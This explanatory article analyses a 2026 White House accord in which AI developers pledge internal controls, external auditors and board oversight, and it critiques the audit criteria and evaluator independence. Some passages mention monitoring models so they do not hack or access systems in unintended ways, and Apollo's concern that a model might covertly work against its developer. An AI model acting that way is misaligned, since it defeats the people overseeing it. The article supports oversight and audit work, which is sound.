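On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

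The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. They will first set up internal controls to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will then check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

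Each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The phrase "operating as intended" makes each company's intentions the criterion. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for attack software, and it does, the filter is operating as intended. An auditor who follows this wording could test whether a control works without asking whether it is strong enough. In a type 2 report on security controls, an accountant addresses both questions.

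The clause also covers less than some descriptions of it suggest. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes auditors assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, but the clause refers to the controls on those systems. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories declared the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A favorable finding about a filter would not justify that much confidence, especially if only the company's board sees it. The accord gives the board committee the auditor's reports but does not commit the company to publishing them.

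### Deadlines and evaluators

The original accord had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

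An auditor may therefore start work a month before the client has written the standards that the auditor will use as criteria, although accountants have to check the criteria before they accept a job. The companies could avoid this by hiring auditors in December to help plan the work and signing the terms of the audit once the standards exist. But an auditor who helps write the standards should not then give an opinion on whether they are adequate.

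Anthropic had already linked its work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture to the accord in October, and was in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR will publish its results.

METR's access goes well beyond Level 1, but how far beyond depends on what METR can choose to examine and how much Anthropic redacts. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

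Some evaluators have proposed their own terms. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on every frontier developer to bring in several evaluation organizations and let them report where they disagree. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developer. The last condition could rule out a consulting firm that earns much more from building products with a developer's models than from evaluating them.

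Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on the risk that a model will covertly work against its developer. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. This would give an auditor a clearer task than checking whether controls operate "as intended". Apollo, which runs evaluations itself, warns that outside evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers can ignore their findings.

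### Drafting a report under the accord

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to assess its controls under the accord. The developer and the details are invented. At Level 1, the scope paragraph of the report might read as follows, with the missing facts in italics:

> From January 11 to February 5, 2027, we assessed whether the misuse filter and monitoring on Model A, version 3, worked as intended. We sent test requests with the filter on and off, read a summary of the safeguards and interviewed four employees. We relied on the developer's account of how it trained the model and did not examine its other models. By "as intended" we mean *(no definition)*. We treated a failure as material if *(no threshold)*. We wrote this report for the board committee and *(other readers not stated)*.

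At Level 2, the auditor would have more time and access:

> From January 11 to June 25, 2027, we assessed whether the filters, monitoring and detection on Model A and the developer's internal coding agent worked as intended. We repeated 12 of the developer's 60 safety tests, read its incident records and unredacted safety case, and interviewed 25 employees. We confirmed that customers were using the version we tested. We assumed that our samples were typical and that the developer was not trying to deceive us. By "as intended" we mean *(no definition)*. We treated a failure as material if *(no threshold)*. We wrote this report for the board committee and *(other readers not stated)*.

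The second paragraph describes much stronger evidence but has the same three gaps. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of the requests for attack help in both audits. If the Level 1 auditor sent 200 requests chosen at random from a large test set, the true rate for that set is probably between about 86% and 94%. If the Level 2 auditor sent 5,000, the true rate is probably between about 89% and 91%. The filter passes if the developer intended it to block 85% of such requests, and fails if the developer intended 95%. The auditor cannot find out which rate the developer intended by sending more requests.

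| Missing fact | Why it matters | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What "as intended" means | It decides whether blocking 90% is a pass | The developer, in its January standards, or a standards board |
| Which failures are material | One missed request for a nerve agent may matter more than 500 for spam | The developer and the board committee, with outside experts |
| Who may read the report | Customers cannot rely on a report they never see | The developer, by agreeing to publish at least a summary |

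The auditor would also have had to negotiate some of the facts in the drafts. The accord covers models in training and deployment, but the developer could have asked the auditor to leave out its internal coding agent or to examine only a single month. Even at Level 2, readers would need to know which systems the auditor did not examine and who decided to exclude them.

### Self-policing or legal duty

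Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised developers' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Straits Times reports that he also compared it to a constitution and said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. The companies described it more modestly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said ways to deal with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. The signatories also acknowledged that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

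Critics doubt that a promise without penalties will change much. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Assurance firms have a different complaint. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, mainly objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the assessors'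 work.

Schellman would benefit from such rules, because an accredited firm could meet them more easily than a small research group, but the objection is still sound. Desai also acknowledges that smaller developers would need a process they can afford, and that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

The accounting profession already sells a partial solution. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination (the usual accountant's report on a technology company's security controls) with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly tests of AI agents. This would give an auditor under the accord some ready-made procedures, but they would help least with the most serious kinds of misuse, where AIUC-1 is less demanding.

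The companies can make the first audits useful without a new law. The most specific promise in the accord is that models will not access technical systems in unintended ways. A company could define unintended access as entering any system without the owner's authorization, and publish the number of cases the auditor finds. The first audits could cover this one control while the companies work on standards for the rest.

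A federal law could make the audits compulsory, but Congress has made little progress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft of the Great American AI Act. It appeared the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. By the end of September, Duball reported, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Unless Congress acts, the first US legal requirement for signatories to undergo a safety audit will be Illinois's, which begins in January 2028 and covers those that qualify as large frontier developers.
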